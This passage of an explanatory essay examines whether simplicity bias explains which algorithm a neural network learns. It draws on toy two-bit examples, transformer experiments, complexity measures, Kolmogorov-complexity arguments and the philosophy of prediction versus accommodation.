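# Simplicity bias as an explanation of which algorithm a neural network learns, and how to test it

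## One training set, several algorithms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. Many different settings of the weights usually reproduce every correct answer in the examples, and these settings can amount to quite different procedures for getting from input to output. The usual explanation for which procedure a training run ends at is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find the simplest one that fits the data. Researchers may call a procedure simple because it has a short description, is a slowly varying function, uses a low-rank matrix, or has small weights, and the explanation's predictions differ in each case.

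Mechanistic interpretability researchers analyze the internals of trained networks to find out what procedure they carry out. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that this work typically leaves open why training produced that procedure. Theorists have long studied which solutions training favors, but mostly to explain why networks do well on new data, and their results can be hard to turn into a prediction about one network on one task.

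### A two-bit example

A network might take two bits as input, x₁ and x₂, each either −1 or +1. The training set contains only pairs in which the two bits are equal, and the correct output is their common value. The only distinct examples are therefore (+1, +1) with answer +1 and (−1, −1) with answer −1. At least five rules fit both examples.

| Rule | Formula | Output on (+1, −1) | Output on (−1, +1) |
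|---|---|---|---|
| Copy x₁ | x₁ | +1 | −1 |
| Copy x₂ | x₂ | −1 | +1 |
| AND (+1 only if both bits are +1) | (x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ − 1)/2 | −1 | −1 |
| OR (+1 if either bit is +1) | (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 1)/2 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0 | 0 |

This training set is ambiguous, meaning that two or more candidate algorithms fit it equally well. Adding a million more pairs with x₁ = x₂ would not rule out any of the five rules, because they differ only on the two missing inputs. Running the network on those two inputs is an out-of-distribution test, meaning a test on inputs that are unlike the training data and for which the candidates give different outputs.

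In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied the general version of this problem, in which some region of the input space never appears in training. If a function equals zero on the whole seen region, adding it to any solution gives another solution that fits the training data equally well. In the two-bit case, x₁ − x₂ is such a function, and adding it to "copy x₂" gives "copy x₁".

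So something other than the data must determine which algorithm the network learns, and in a small enough network we can work out the result by hand. Suppose a network has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the training data. Here x₁ equals x₂ in every training pair, so both weights always get the same nudge and their difference never changes. Their sum moves to 1, at which point the network fits the data.

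If both weights start at zero, they both end at 1/2 and the network computes the average. If they start at 0.6 and 0, they end at 0.8 and 0.2, and the network outputs +0.6 on (+1, −1). Rounded to the nearest bit, its output is then a copy of x₁. In practice, a random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so two seeds can produce two algorithms from the same training set.

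Weight decay is a term in training that steadily shrinks the weights. The data doesn't constrain the difference between w₁ and w₂, so weight decay shrinks that difference toward zero, and every seed ends close to the average. The average also has the smallest weight norm of the linear rules in the table. The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's weights, usually as the square root of the sum of their squares. It is about 0.71 for the average and 1 for either copying rule.

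A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one solution rather than another that also fits the training data. In this toy network, the bias comes from the linear form of the output, the starting weights and weight decay. In large networks it comes from far more sources, and the outcome is harder to predict.

### Function, algorithm, circuit

The five rules above are different functions. A function here is the complete list of inputs and their outputs. An algorithm is the step-by-step procedure a network uses to get from input to output, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

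XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is true, is a standard example. It can be computed as "either bit, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which involve different intermediate steps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, enumerated the formulas for XOR that use only AND, OR and negation, nested at most three deep, and found 56. All of them give the same output on every possible input, so an out-of-distribution test cannot distinguish them. To decide which one a network uses, researchers have to look at its internal activity.

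Most current work describes a mechanism as a circuit, meaning the particular weights, neurons and attention heads that carry out an algorithm in one trained network. A neuron adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function; attention heads are part of the transformer, described below. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that there are other ways to describe a mechanism. In the 1990s, researchers described some networks as finite-state automata, machines that step between a fixed set of states as they read their input.

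Finding the circuit is less clear-cut than the definition suggests. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, then tested its subnetworks one by one. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had on average more than 500 consistent interpretations as logic gates. They could count these because the network is tiny, and they do not show that the same holds in large language models. Still, finding a subnetwork that works is not enough to show that a network learned a particular algorithm.

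### Ambiguity in 270 transformers

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) in effect ran the two-bit experiment at a larger scale, using small transformers. Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, process a sequence of symbols through a stack of layers. In each layer, units called attention heads let every position draw information from other positions.

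The task was to label strings of parentheses as true or false. One candidate rule labels a string true if it has as many closing as opening parentheses. The other also requires correct nesting, meaning that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. Half of the million training strings satisfied both rules, and the other half satisfied neither. For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers used a thousand strings with equal counts but bad nesting, such as "())(".

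All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training. On the unfamiliar test strings, they split into distinct groups. Some counted parentheses, others checked nesting, and a small third group used neither rule and called a string true if it began with an opening parenthesis. This third rule gets half of the false training strings wrong, so these networks cannot have relied on it for strings like those in training, even though it determined their answers on the test strings.

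Networks with one layer never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on the seed and the training settings. Weight decay pushed networks of one and three layers toward counting and networks of two layers toward nesting. Li and colleagues infer that the simplest rule depends on such settings. They may be right, but the inference assumes that training finds the simplest rule. The results are also consistent with something other than simplicity determining which rule a network learns. The shortcut also shows that the candidate set, the list of algorithms that training is assumed to select from, may omit the one the network actually learns.

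### The simplicity explanation as a claim

Suppose algorithms A₁, …, Aₖ all fit the training set, and let C be a simplicity measure, a rule that assigns each of them a number for its complexity. Simplicity bias, as an explanation, is the claim that training tends to end at the algorithm with the lowest C. Most authors claim a preference, not a law. For instance, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a "tendency to favor simple functions over complex ones".

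Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives an example in which the preference for simplicity is built in by design. The model is a high-order polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, fitted to some points with a penalty on each squared coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the points lie on a straight line, many wiggly curves also pass through all of them, but the straight line has the smallest penalty, so the fit is a straight line. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, because the wiggly curves remain available and the fit will use them if simpler curves don't match the data. In a neural network, nobody specifies such a penalty for the algorithms of interest, and the claim is that training behaves as though there were one.

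Most of this literature is about why networks generalize, that is, why they do well on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, split the argument into three steps: training has a built-in preference among solutions that fit, the preference is for simplicity, and simplicity helps generalization. They find the last step unsupported, because they know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual solution to its success on new data. An explanation of which algorithm a network learns doesn't need the last step, but it does need the first two. The second is easy to claim, because almost any preference counts as one for simplicity under some measure.

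*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues for simplicity bias but treats it as one of many inductive biases that networks probably have. A general tendency toward simple functions could exist without determining which of two particular candidates a network learns.

### Four families of measure

**Description length** is the number of bits needed to state something. Its theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a fixed programming language. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop can print. A string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Switching languages changes the complexity of every object by at most a fixed constant, which matters little for long strings but can be larger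 than any difference between objects as small as the two-bit rules. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers substitute a computable count, such as the size of a compressed file.

**Frequency and degree** measure how intricately the output depends on the input. A low-frequency function varies slowly as its input changes. Networks tend to fit the slowly varying parts of a function first, which is called spectral bias, after *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). For functions of bits, the counterpart of frequency is degree, which is the number of inputs in the largest product when the function is written as a sum of products of its inputs, as in the table above. Copying has degree 1, while AND and OR have degree 2 because of the term x₁x₂. Abbe and colleagues also use a finer measure that adds up the squared coefficients at each degree and compares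 functions from the highest degree down. By that measure, the average (1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2) is simpler than either copying rule (1).

Networks store most of their weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The **rank** of a matrix is the largest number of rows you can pick so that none can be built by adding multiples of the others. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of a single row.

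**Weight norm** is an appealing measure because of a known result for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. Gradient descent there converges to the solution with the smallest norm, as Razin and Cohen (2020) recall in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*. The two-bit network described earlier, which started from zero, was an example.

Degree is a property of the function, so it is the same for all 56 formulas for XOR and cannot explain why a network uses one formula rather than another. Weight norm can differ between networks that compute the same function, so it could in principle distinguish their circuits.

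### The same candidates in a different order

Small cases show that the choice of measure matters. The parity of twenty bits, each −1 or +1, is their product. A very short program computes it ("multiply all the bits"), but its degree is 20, the highest possible. A weighted sum of the same bits, with random weights each stored to 16 bits of precision, has degree 1 but almost certainly can't be described in much less than the 320 bits that the weights take up. Parity therefore has the shorter description but the higher degree. Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, use this contrast to argue that description length and degree are independent.

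Minimizing rank and minimizing norm can give different values for a missing matrix entry. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has 2 in the top right corner, 2 in the bottom left and 1 in the bottom right, and the top left entry is missing from the training data. If the four entries are themselves the weights, their norm is smallest when the missing entry is 0. The rank is lowest when it is 4, because the top row is then twice the bottom row. Razin and Cohen give a more extreme example, in which the known entries are 1, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 2 and 1. The standard matrix norms are again smallest when the missing entry is 0, but the matrix approaches rank one only as that entry grows without limit.

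Measures that sound alike can also rank functions differently. Entropy is highest when a function's outputs split evenly between its two values. Sensitivity counts how often flipping one input bit changes the output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) notes that a function which copies one of its input bits has maximum entropy but very low sensitivity. In the two-bit example, AND outputs +1 on only one of four inputs, so it is simpler than copying by entropy (0.81 bits against 1), but it is more complex by degree.

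How the inputs are encoded also matters. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) found that when inputs have more than two possible values, a preference for low degree can hold under one numerical encoding of those values and fail under another.

With this much freedom in choosing a measure, someone who already knows which algorithm a network learned can often find one that ranks that algorithm as the simplest. In the two-bit example, the average has the lowest weight norm, while AND has lower entropy than copying.

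### Three tasks that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a few controlled tasks for which researchers can write down the candidates in advance.

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a clock with 59 positions. A network trained on only some of the possible sums could memorize them or learn a general method, such as the Fourier algorithm, which treats numbers as angles. Power and colleagues (2022) also used modular addition to study grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data.

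In in-context learning, a network learns a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. In the linear regression version, the input lists several points on a line, and the network must predict the line's height at a new position. If all the training lines came from a limited collection, the network could identify which line the points came from, or it could fit a line to them from scratch. On lines from the collection, the two methods give much the same answers.

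In question formation, a task from linguistics, the network turns a statement into a yes/no question, so "The boy is hungry" becomes "Is the boy hungry?" A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules produce the same question from that sentence, but they produce different questions from "The boy who can swim is hungry", which the linear rule turns into "Can the boy who swim is hungry?"

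## When a simplicity explanation can be wrong

On any of these three tasks, a simplicity explanation may be post-hoc, meaning that somebody chose the simplicity measure or the candidate algorithms after seeing which algorithm the network learned. The explanation might still be true, but the same person could probably have explained the opposite outcome too. If four measures each ranked two candidates by an independent coin toss, at least one would rank the learned algorithm as simpler with probability 15/16, even if training had no preference for simplicity. Real measures tend to agree more often than coin tosses do, which lowers this probability but doesn't remove the problem.

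*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) says that work crediting simplicity bias for neural networks' success had left the notion of a simple model "vague and only intuitive".

### Simple by definition

One version of the explanation can't be wrong, because it defines "simple" as "what training favors". Suppose that 90 out of 100 runs of the earlier two-bit network end at "copy x₁" and 10 end at "copy x₂". If we define a rule's complexity as −log₂ of its share of the runs, copying x₁ has a complexity of 0.15 bits and copying x₂ has 3.3 bits, so training favors the simpler rule. If the counts had been reversed, the complexities would have been reversed too, and training would still have favored the simpler rule. The shares predict the next hundred runs fairly well, but calling one rule simpler adds nothing to that prediction.

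In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "trivial simplicity" for the sense in which we could call a hypothesis simpler just because it is more probable. If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and so trivially simpler. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that, given some independent notion of simplicity, simpler hypotheses are more probable before any evidence comes in. Carlsmith warns that people who take Occam's razor for granted easily confuse it with the trivial version.

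For learned algorithms, a substantive simplicity explanation needs a measure C that someone could compute without looking at which algorithm training found. Without such a measure, the explanation can easily become circular. For example, someone might call one algorithm simpler than another because gradient descent reaches it sooner, and then cite its simplicity to explain why it came first.

### Twenty bits in another language

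Kolmogorov complexity avoids the circle, since it depends on programs and not on training. Its weakness is the choice of programming language. Write K_U(s) for the complexity in bits of a string s in language U. For any two languages U and V that can express every computation, the fixed constant mentioned earlier is a number c such that

|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| < c for every string s.

This is the invariance theorem. It holds because you can run a V program in U by putting an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of it. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program, so switching from V to U adds at most that length to the shortest program.

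Suppose that algorithm A takes 100 bits in U and algorithm B takes 120, and that c is 50. In V, A could take nearly 150 bits and B little more than 70. A is certain to remain shorter only if c is 10 or less, because the two lengths can change in opposite directions. Interpreters are much longer than 10 bits. *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) gives the typical length of a universal machine as hundreds to thousands of bits, and notes that the dependence on language is most troublesome for strings shorter than that, a problem Kolmogorov had already recognized.

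It is easy to reverse which of two things counts as simpler by changing the machine or language used to measure complexity. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any sequence, some machine gives it minimal complexity. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a universal machine that hardly ever outputs a row of zeros, so that such a row counts as more complex than any other string of the same length. These machines are contrived, but ordinary design choices matter too. A language with a built-in remainder operator states modular addition in a few symbols, as (a + b) mod 59. In a drawing language whose basic instruction is rotation, it might be shorter to turn by a steps, turn by b more, and read off the position than to write out that formula.

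A comparison of complexity also depends on whether someone chooses the language before or after the object. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines Ray Solomonoff's idealized prediction method, which gives more weight to sequences with short programs. If you fix two languages and then look at longer and longer sequences, the complexity per symbol becomes the same in both, but if you fix one sequence and then choose the languages, the difference between its two complexities "can be literally anything". The second case applies to a researcher who explains a circuit that someone has already found.

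One reply is that some languages are more natural than others. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), suggest assembly language, the elementary instructions of a computer processor, as a fairly unbiased choice. Many discussions seem to make the stronger assumption that simplicity is objective and that the various measures all track it imperfectly, which Carlsmith calls "simplicity realism". Carlsmith has the impression that different measures often agree, but notes that this could have many explanations and does not assume realism.

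I don't think choosing a natural programming language makes a 20-bit lead meaningful, since two reasonable assembly languages could easily differ by more than that. But a rule for addition takes one line of code, while a table of arbitrary answers to all 3,481 sums on the 59-position clock takes about 20,000 bits (3,481 × log₂ 59), and no ordinary language would make the table shorter than the rule. So description length can distinguish a rule from an arbitrary table, but it's much less dependable for comparing two short rules.

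### Every predictor favors something

In information theory, every probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives an outcome of probability p a description of −log₂ p bits, so likelier outcomes get shorter descriptions. Sterkenburg concludes that any predictor a computer can run corresponds to some description-length function, and so has some simplicity bias. Even a predictor that always expected the digits of one particular phone number would have one, under a code that gives that number a very short description. Sterkenburg adds that for any predictor a computer can run, someone could design a universal machine and computing limits under which it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal.

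The claim that a network has a simplicity bias is a finding only if the measure of simplicity wasn't derived from the network's own preferences. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues used such a measure. They drew a network's weights at random many times, recorded how often each Boolean function appeared, and compared that frequency with how well Lempel-Ziv, a standard compression method, could shrink the function's description. Compressible functions appeared far more often, which the definition of Lempel-Ziv did not guarantee. Sterkenburg calls the result interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating one compressor as a universal standard of simplicity. On this view, Mingard and colleagues identified one particular inductive bias, and researchers still have to work out what kinds of data it suits.

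### Letting the network set the measure

The best reply to both objections is to choose the simplicity measure in advance and base it on the network itself. Carlsmith suggests "parameter simplicity", roughly the number of weights a network uses to encode an algorithm. This avoids rewriting the algorithm in an arbitrary programming language, and it counts a resource that training has to work with. Carlsmith doesn't settle how to count the weights in practice.

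Weight norm works the same way. In the two-bit network, researchers can compute the norms of the average and the copying rules before training starts. These norms depend on the architecture instead of a programming language. The rules may rank differently in another architecture, but researchers can test that prediction by training it.

We still have some freedom in how we measure size. If we use the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares, the average and both copying rules tie at 1. Weight decay shrinks the sum of the squares, which is a good reason to use squares because it comes from the training method and not from the result.

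Shah and colleagues based their measure of simplicity on the task, defining a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a perfect decision boundary needs. In one of their datasets, each example was a list of 50 numbers with one of two labels. The sign of the first number determined the label, so one cut separated the classes, giving it a complexity of 1. Each of the other 49 numbers also determined the label, but the classes alternated in five bands along its range, so separating them took four cuts, giving each a complexity of 4.

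They also had a rival expectation, based on results for linear networks. Theorists had proved that when a straight boundary can separate the data, gradient descent leads these networks to the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the distance to the nearest example. A large margin on this dataset requires using all the features, but the trained networks used only the first number. Shuffling that number among the examples reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 did not change it. The networks relied on this simple feature even after the researchers blurred it so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the others still allowed 100%.

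Shah and colleagues' explanation could have failed, because a network that used all 50 numbers would have counted against simplicity bias as they defined it. But their definition is hard to apply to other data. When they stacked pictures of handwritten digits on pictures of vehicles, they treated the digits as the simpler feature only by analogy with the first dataset. For modular addition or question formation, it's unclear what the number of cuts would mean.

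### Adaptive stories in biology

Biologists had a similar argument decades earlier. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) criticized biologists who divided an organism into separate traits and then proposed a story about how natural selection had shaped each one for some function. If a trait looked less than ideal, they usually attributed this to a trade-off with another trait, so imperfection counted as adaptation too. If one story failed, they could replace it with another.

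The title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on round arches. The arches necessarily leave tapering triangular spaces between them, called spandrels. Mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces to hold them. Similarly, the two-bit network ends up roughly copying one input when its starting weights are unequal enough. The imbalance is only left over from the start, but an observer might think the network ignores the other input because doing so is simpler.

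Appealing to a trade-off can protect a simplicity explanation from contrary evidence, as it did for the adaptive explanations. In the parentheses experiment, the rule that weight decay favored changed with the number of layers. If the simplest rule can depend on the number of layers in any way, every such result fits the explanation. The idea is testable only if someone says beforehand which rule is simplest at four layers.

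The comparison with biology is imperfect because explanations are easier to test in machine learning. Nobody can rerun the evolution of a species a few hundred times with different starting conditions, but Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers. Researchers also know exactly what quantity training minimizes, and they can save the network at every stage.

The last of these is the remedy Naomi Saphra proposes in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). Saphra objects to methods that use only the finished network, because without its training history it is hard to tell "a pleasing story from a useful analysis". A structure in the finished network may be left over from early training, or may be a side effect with no function. Saphra also remarks that a feature's presence at the end of training reveals little about inductive bias on its own. This applies directly to simplicity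 explanations, although Saphra's criticism is broader.

Saphra gives an example from her own work. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers from different seeds and found that they fell into clusters that generalized differently. Training runs might have been trapped in separate regions, or one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other. The finished networks alone could not show which explanation was right, so the team looked at several saved stages of training. Networks central to a cluster became more firmly part of it over time, although some others did move to the better cluster, so the first explanation was mostly right. Saphra also says that observing training is often not enough, because causal claims need interventions. For simplicity bias, that would mean changing something that alters the ranking of the candidate algorithms and seeing whether the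 learned algorithm changes too.

### Evidence that came before the theory

An explanation can be credible even if the result it explains was already known. Since the 1840s, astronomers had known that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. The excess is about 43 arc-seconds (0.012 degrees) per century. Einstein's general theory of relativity, announced in 1915, implied almost exactly this excess.

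Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, calculated how strongly the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit supports Einstein's theory. They compared it with a "fudged" Newtonian theory that has an adjustable number, such as the mass of an undiscovered planet. They spread the fudged theory's predictions over a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 50 arc-seconds, because much larger effects would have disturbed the orbits of other planets. The measured value in the 1920s was 41.6. Its probability density was 0.16 under Einstein's theory and 0.0056 under the fudged one, a ratio of 28.6 to 1. Changing the width of the bell curve never brings the ratio below about 27.8. Einstein's theory had no adjustable number, so a measurement of 20 would have refuted it, and the support is just as strong even though astronomers had the number before the theory.

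Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether a theory came before or after the evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an extreme position, the null support thesis, that a theory gets no support from facts used to build it. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. If you draw many tickets and use them to estimate the share of black ones, the draws strongly support your estimate even though you built it from them. Deborah Mayo's criterion explains why. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it, and an estimate computed from a large sample is unlikely to fit that sample while being badly wrong. Searching through dozens of possible correlations for an impressive one is not a severe test, because one will usually appear by chance. Trying simplicity measures until one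 ranks the learned algorithm as simplest has the same defect.

John Worrall's account, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seems to me the most useful for simplicity explanations. Worrall separates the core of a theory from its free parameters. In the wave theory of light, the core is that light is a wave, and the wavelength of sodium light is a free parameter. Physicists can compute that wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark fringes that sodium light makes after passing through two slits. The fringes support "light is a wave with this wavelength" only if something else supports the wave theory. If the theory, using that wavelength, then correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that result supports the core as well.

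The core of a simplicity explanation is that training prefers algorithms with low C, and the choice of C is the free parameter. If somebody picks weight norm because it gives the right answer for modular addition, that result is a reason to use weight norm if training has a simplicity bias, but it is not evidence that training has one. If weight norm, unchanged, also gives the right answer for a task that played no part in choosing it, that does support the core, even if the result on the new task was already published.

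Passing even a fair test between two candidate algorithms provides only modest evidence for a simplicity explanation. Jefferys and Berger imagine a friend who may be flipping a two-headed coin. Each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed rather than fair, so five heads in a row multiply them by 32, while a single tail rules out the two-headed coin. The odds change in the same way for an explanation that predicts one of two algorithms with certainty, compared with a 50% guess. If the explanation gives the simpler algorithm a probability of only 90%, a success multiplies its odds by 1.8 and a failure divides them by 5. Ten successes on unrelated tasks would multiply the odds by about 357. Running more seeds on one task shows how reliably training produces the same algorithm there, but each run tests the same simplicity ranking.

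### Four questions

The evidence on each kind of simplicity depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **Did the researchers fix the measure beforehand?** Dates are a useful sign, but an old result can pass if the measure follows from the architecture, the training method or the task. Readers of a finished paper often can't tell how many measures its authors tried, which is one good reason to trust a published prediction more.

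2. **Did they fix the candidate set beforehand?** Leaving out a simpler algorithm that the network failed to learn can make the learned one look simplest. By weight norm, for example, copying x₁ ties for first place among the linear rules in the two-bit table only if someone omits the average. The opposite error is to leave out the algorithm that the network did learn, as with the transformers that looked only at the first parenthesis.

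3. **How strong a preference did they state?** "Training tends toward simple algorithms" fits almost any single result. Comparing candidates one pair at a time can also mislead. If one simple algorithm has a probability of 10% and ninety complex ones have 1% each, the simple one is ten times as likely as any other, yet nine runs in ten end at a complex one.

4. **Would a rival measure have predicted something else?** If description length, degree and weight norm all favor the same algorithm, a network that learns it gives no reason to prefer one measure over another. The dataset with one easy number and 49 harder ones was informative because the largest margin required all fifty.

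## Short programs: what Kolmogorov-style arguments predict

Description length is a good first measure of simplicity because there is a theoretical reason to expect networks to favor functions with short descriptions. The argument starts with untrained networks.

### Random weights favor compressible functions

A neural network with randomly chosen weights computes some function. The parameter-function map is the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Many settings give the same function, and some functions account for a far larger share of the settings than others.

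In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured these shares for a small network with seven input bits, two layers of 40 neurons and one output bit. Seven bits can form 2⁷ = 128 different inputs, so each function is a row of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible rows. The network fit all of 1,000 randomly chosen rows, so it can probably compute almost any row. The researchers then drew 100 million random settings of the weights. Some functions came up many times, although the chance of getting any function even twice would be less than 1 in 10²² if all functions were equally likely.

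As in Mingard and colleagues' later experiment, the frequent functions were compressible. Both teams' Lempel-Ziv method reads the row of outputs from left to right and cuts it into pieces, each the shortest one that has not appeared before. A repetitive row needs few pieces and so gets a low complexity, written here as K_LZ(f). If P(f) is the share of random settings that produce the function f, the results roughly fit the bound

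P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K_LZ(f) + b).

The constants a and b depend on the network and the compression method but not on f. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0, so ten extra bits of complexity reduce the upper bound on a function's probability by a factor of about 14. A function with more than about 70 bits of complexity should appear less than once in 100 million draws.

The bound is modeled on the coding theorem, a result by Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin. Suppose you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, then run it on a universal computer. Any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so an object with a short program is a likely output. By the theorem, an object's shortest program determines its probability up to a constant factor. The probability of an object x is therefore about 2^(−K(x)), where K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length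 of that program. An ordinary neural network isn't a universal computer, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Dingle and colleagues had derived a weaker version for other kinds of maps, and Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that networks meet its conditions. They acknowledged that the bound is not yet fully rigorous for strings this short.

The bound is also only an upper limit on a function's probability. Functions that turn up in random sampling tend to have probabilities close to the bound, but a simple function can still be rare. The bound alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a candidate with a complexity of 40 bits is more probable than one with 60.

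Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures, including the entropy of the outputs and the length of the shortest Boolean formula. This makes the finding more robust, but the experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer description length over entropy.

### From random weights to trained networks

To apply this to training, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* treats P(f) as a Bayesian prior, meaning the probability of each function before any data come in. The training set S then eliminates every function that gets an example wrong. The survivors keep their relative probabilities, so for two functions A and B that both fit,

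P(A given S) / P(B given S) = P(A) / P(B).

If training behaves like Bayesian updating, two candidate functions that both fit an ambiguous training set have the same relative odds after training as before. One could in principle measure the odds before training by drawing random weights. The candidates include every function the network can compute.

Mingard and colleagues tested the approach on seven-bit functions, using a network with ten layers of 40 neurons. There are too many functions to check one by one, so they grouped them by complexity. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks whose functions had that complexity by the likelihood, which is the chance that a function at that level fits a random training set. For example, a function that is wrong on 8 of the 128 inputs fits 64 random examples with a probability of about (15/16)⁶⁴, or 1.6%. They averaged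 the likelihood over the five most accurate functions at each level. Then they trained networks from 1,000 random starts, and the complexities of the learned functions followed the main trends of the prediction. This held for simple and complex targets and for several training set sizes.

They also found a way to change the bias, which earlier work had mostly failed to do. The neurons in their networks used the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Such a network is in an ordered regime when its random weights are small, meaning that similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers, but large weights put it in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. They moved the network into the chaotic regime by raising the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8.

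Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 8 weakened the simplicity bias but did not remove it. Even at 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. These networks still mostly computed complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. At a standard deviation of 1, the probability of each function falls with complexity about as fast as the number of functions rises, so random networks are spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. At 8, the probability falls too slowly to offset the growing number of functions. As in the earlier example with ninety complex algorithms, comparing functions one pair at a time would be misleading because it ignores how many complex functions there are.

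The difference persisted after training. When the training set contained 64 of the 128 inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fitted it. Networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 most often learned a function simpler than the target, while those with a standard deviation of 8 typically learned one more complex than the target. The second group made many more mistakes on the held-out inputs when the target was simple, but both groups did badly when it was very complex.

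This comes close to the kind of intervention Saphra recommends, since the researchers changed the bias and the learned functions changed as predicted. Larger starting weights also alter how gradient descent moves through weight space, so the simplicity bias may not be the only thing that changed. But the close match with the Bayesian prediction makes it likely that the prior was the main cause.

### Why this doesn't rank two algorithms

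Like degree, this kind of complexity is the same for all 56 formulas for XOR, so the bound cannot explain why a network uses one rather than another. One could instead ask what share of weight settings implements each algorithm, but compressing the outputs doesn't measure that share.

The argument also assumes that training finds each function about as often as a random search that draws weights until they fit the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared such a search with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random part of the training data. The probabilities of functions that fitted the training set varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the ones that random sampling favored. The researchers called the remaining differences, which depend on the optimizer, second-order effects.

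A factor of ten is small on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it can decide the outcome between two candidates that are about equally simple. In the parentheses experiment described earlier, both the counting rule and the nesting rule are short, and weight decay was enough to shift networks from one to the other. So the argument from random weights, like description length in general, doesn't help much in choosing between two short rules.

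Measuring the odds directly is rarely feasible either. For example, a practical number of random weight draws would almost certainly never produce a network that adds modulo 59, so nobody can count how often each candidate algorithm appears.

### Weight norm and program length

Weight decay offers a second possible route from training to short programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that, for one class of networks, the smallest weights that can compute a function closely track the length of its shortest program. Let N(f) be the smallest possible sum of the squared weights among all networks in the class that compute f, in units of δ², where δ is the smallest step between weight values. Then

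N(f) ÷ (K(f) / log₂ K(f)) → 1 as K(f) → ∞.

The same holds if the sum uses absolute values or higher powers instead of squares.

The class consists of looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and add a position to their working memory each time. This lets them run any program, whereas an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each weight must be a multiple of δ within a fixed range.

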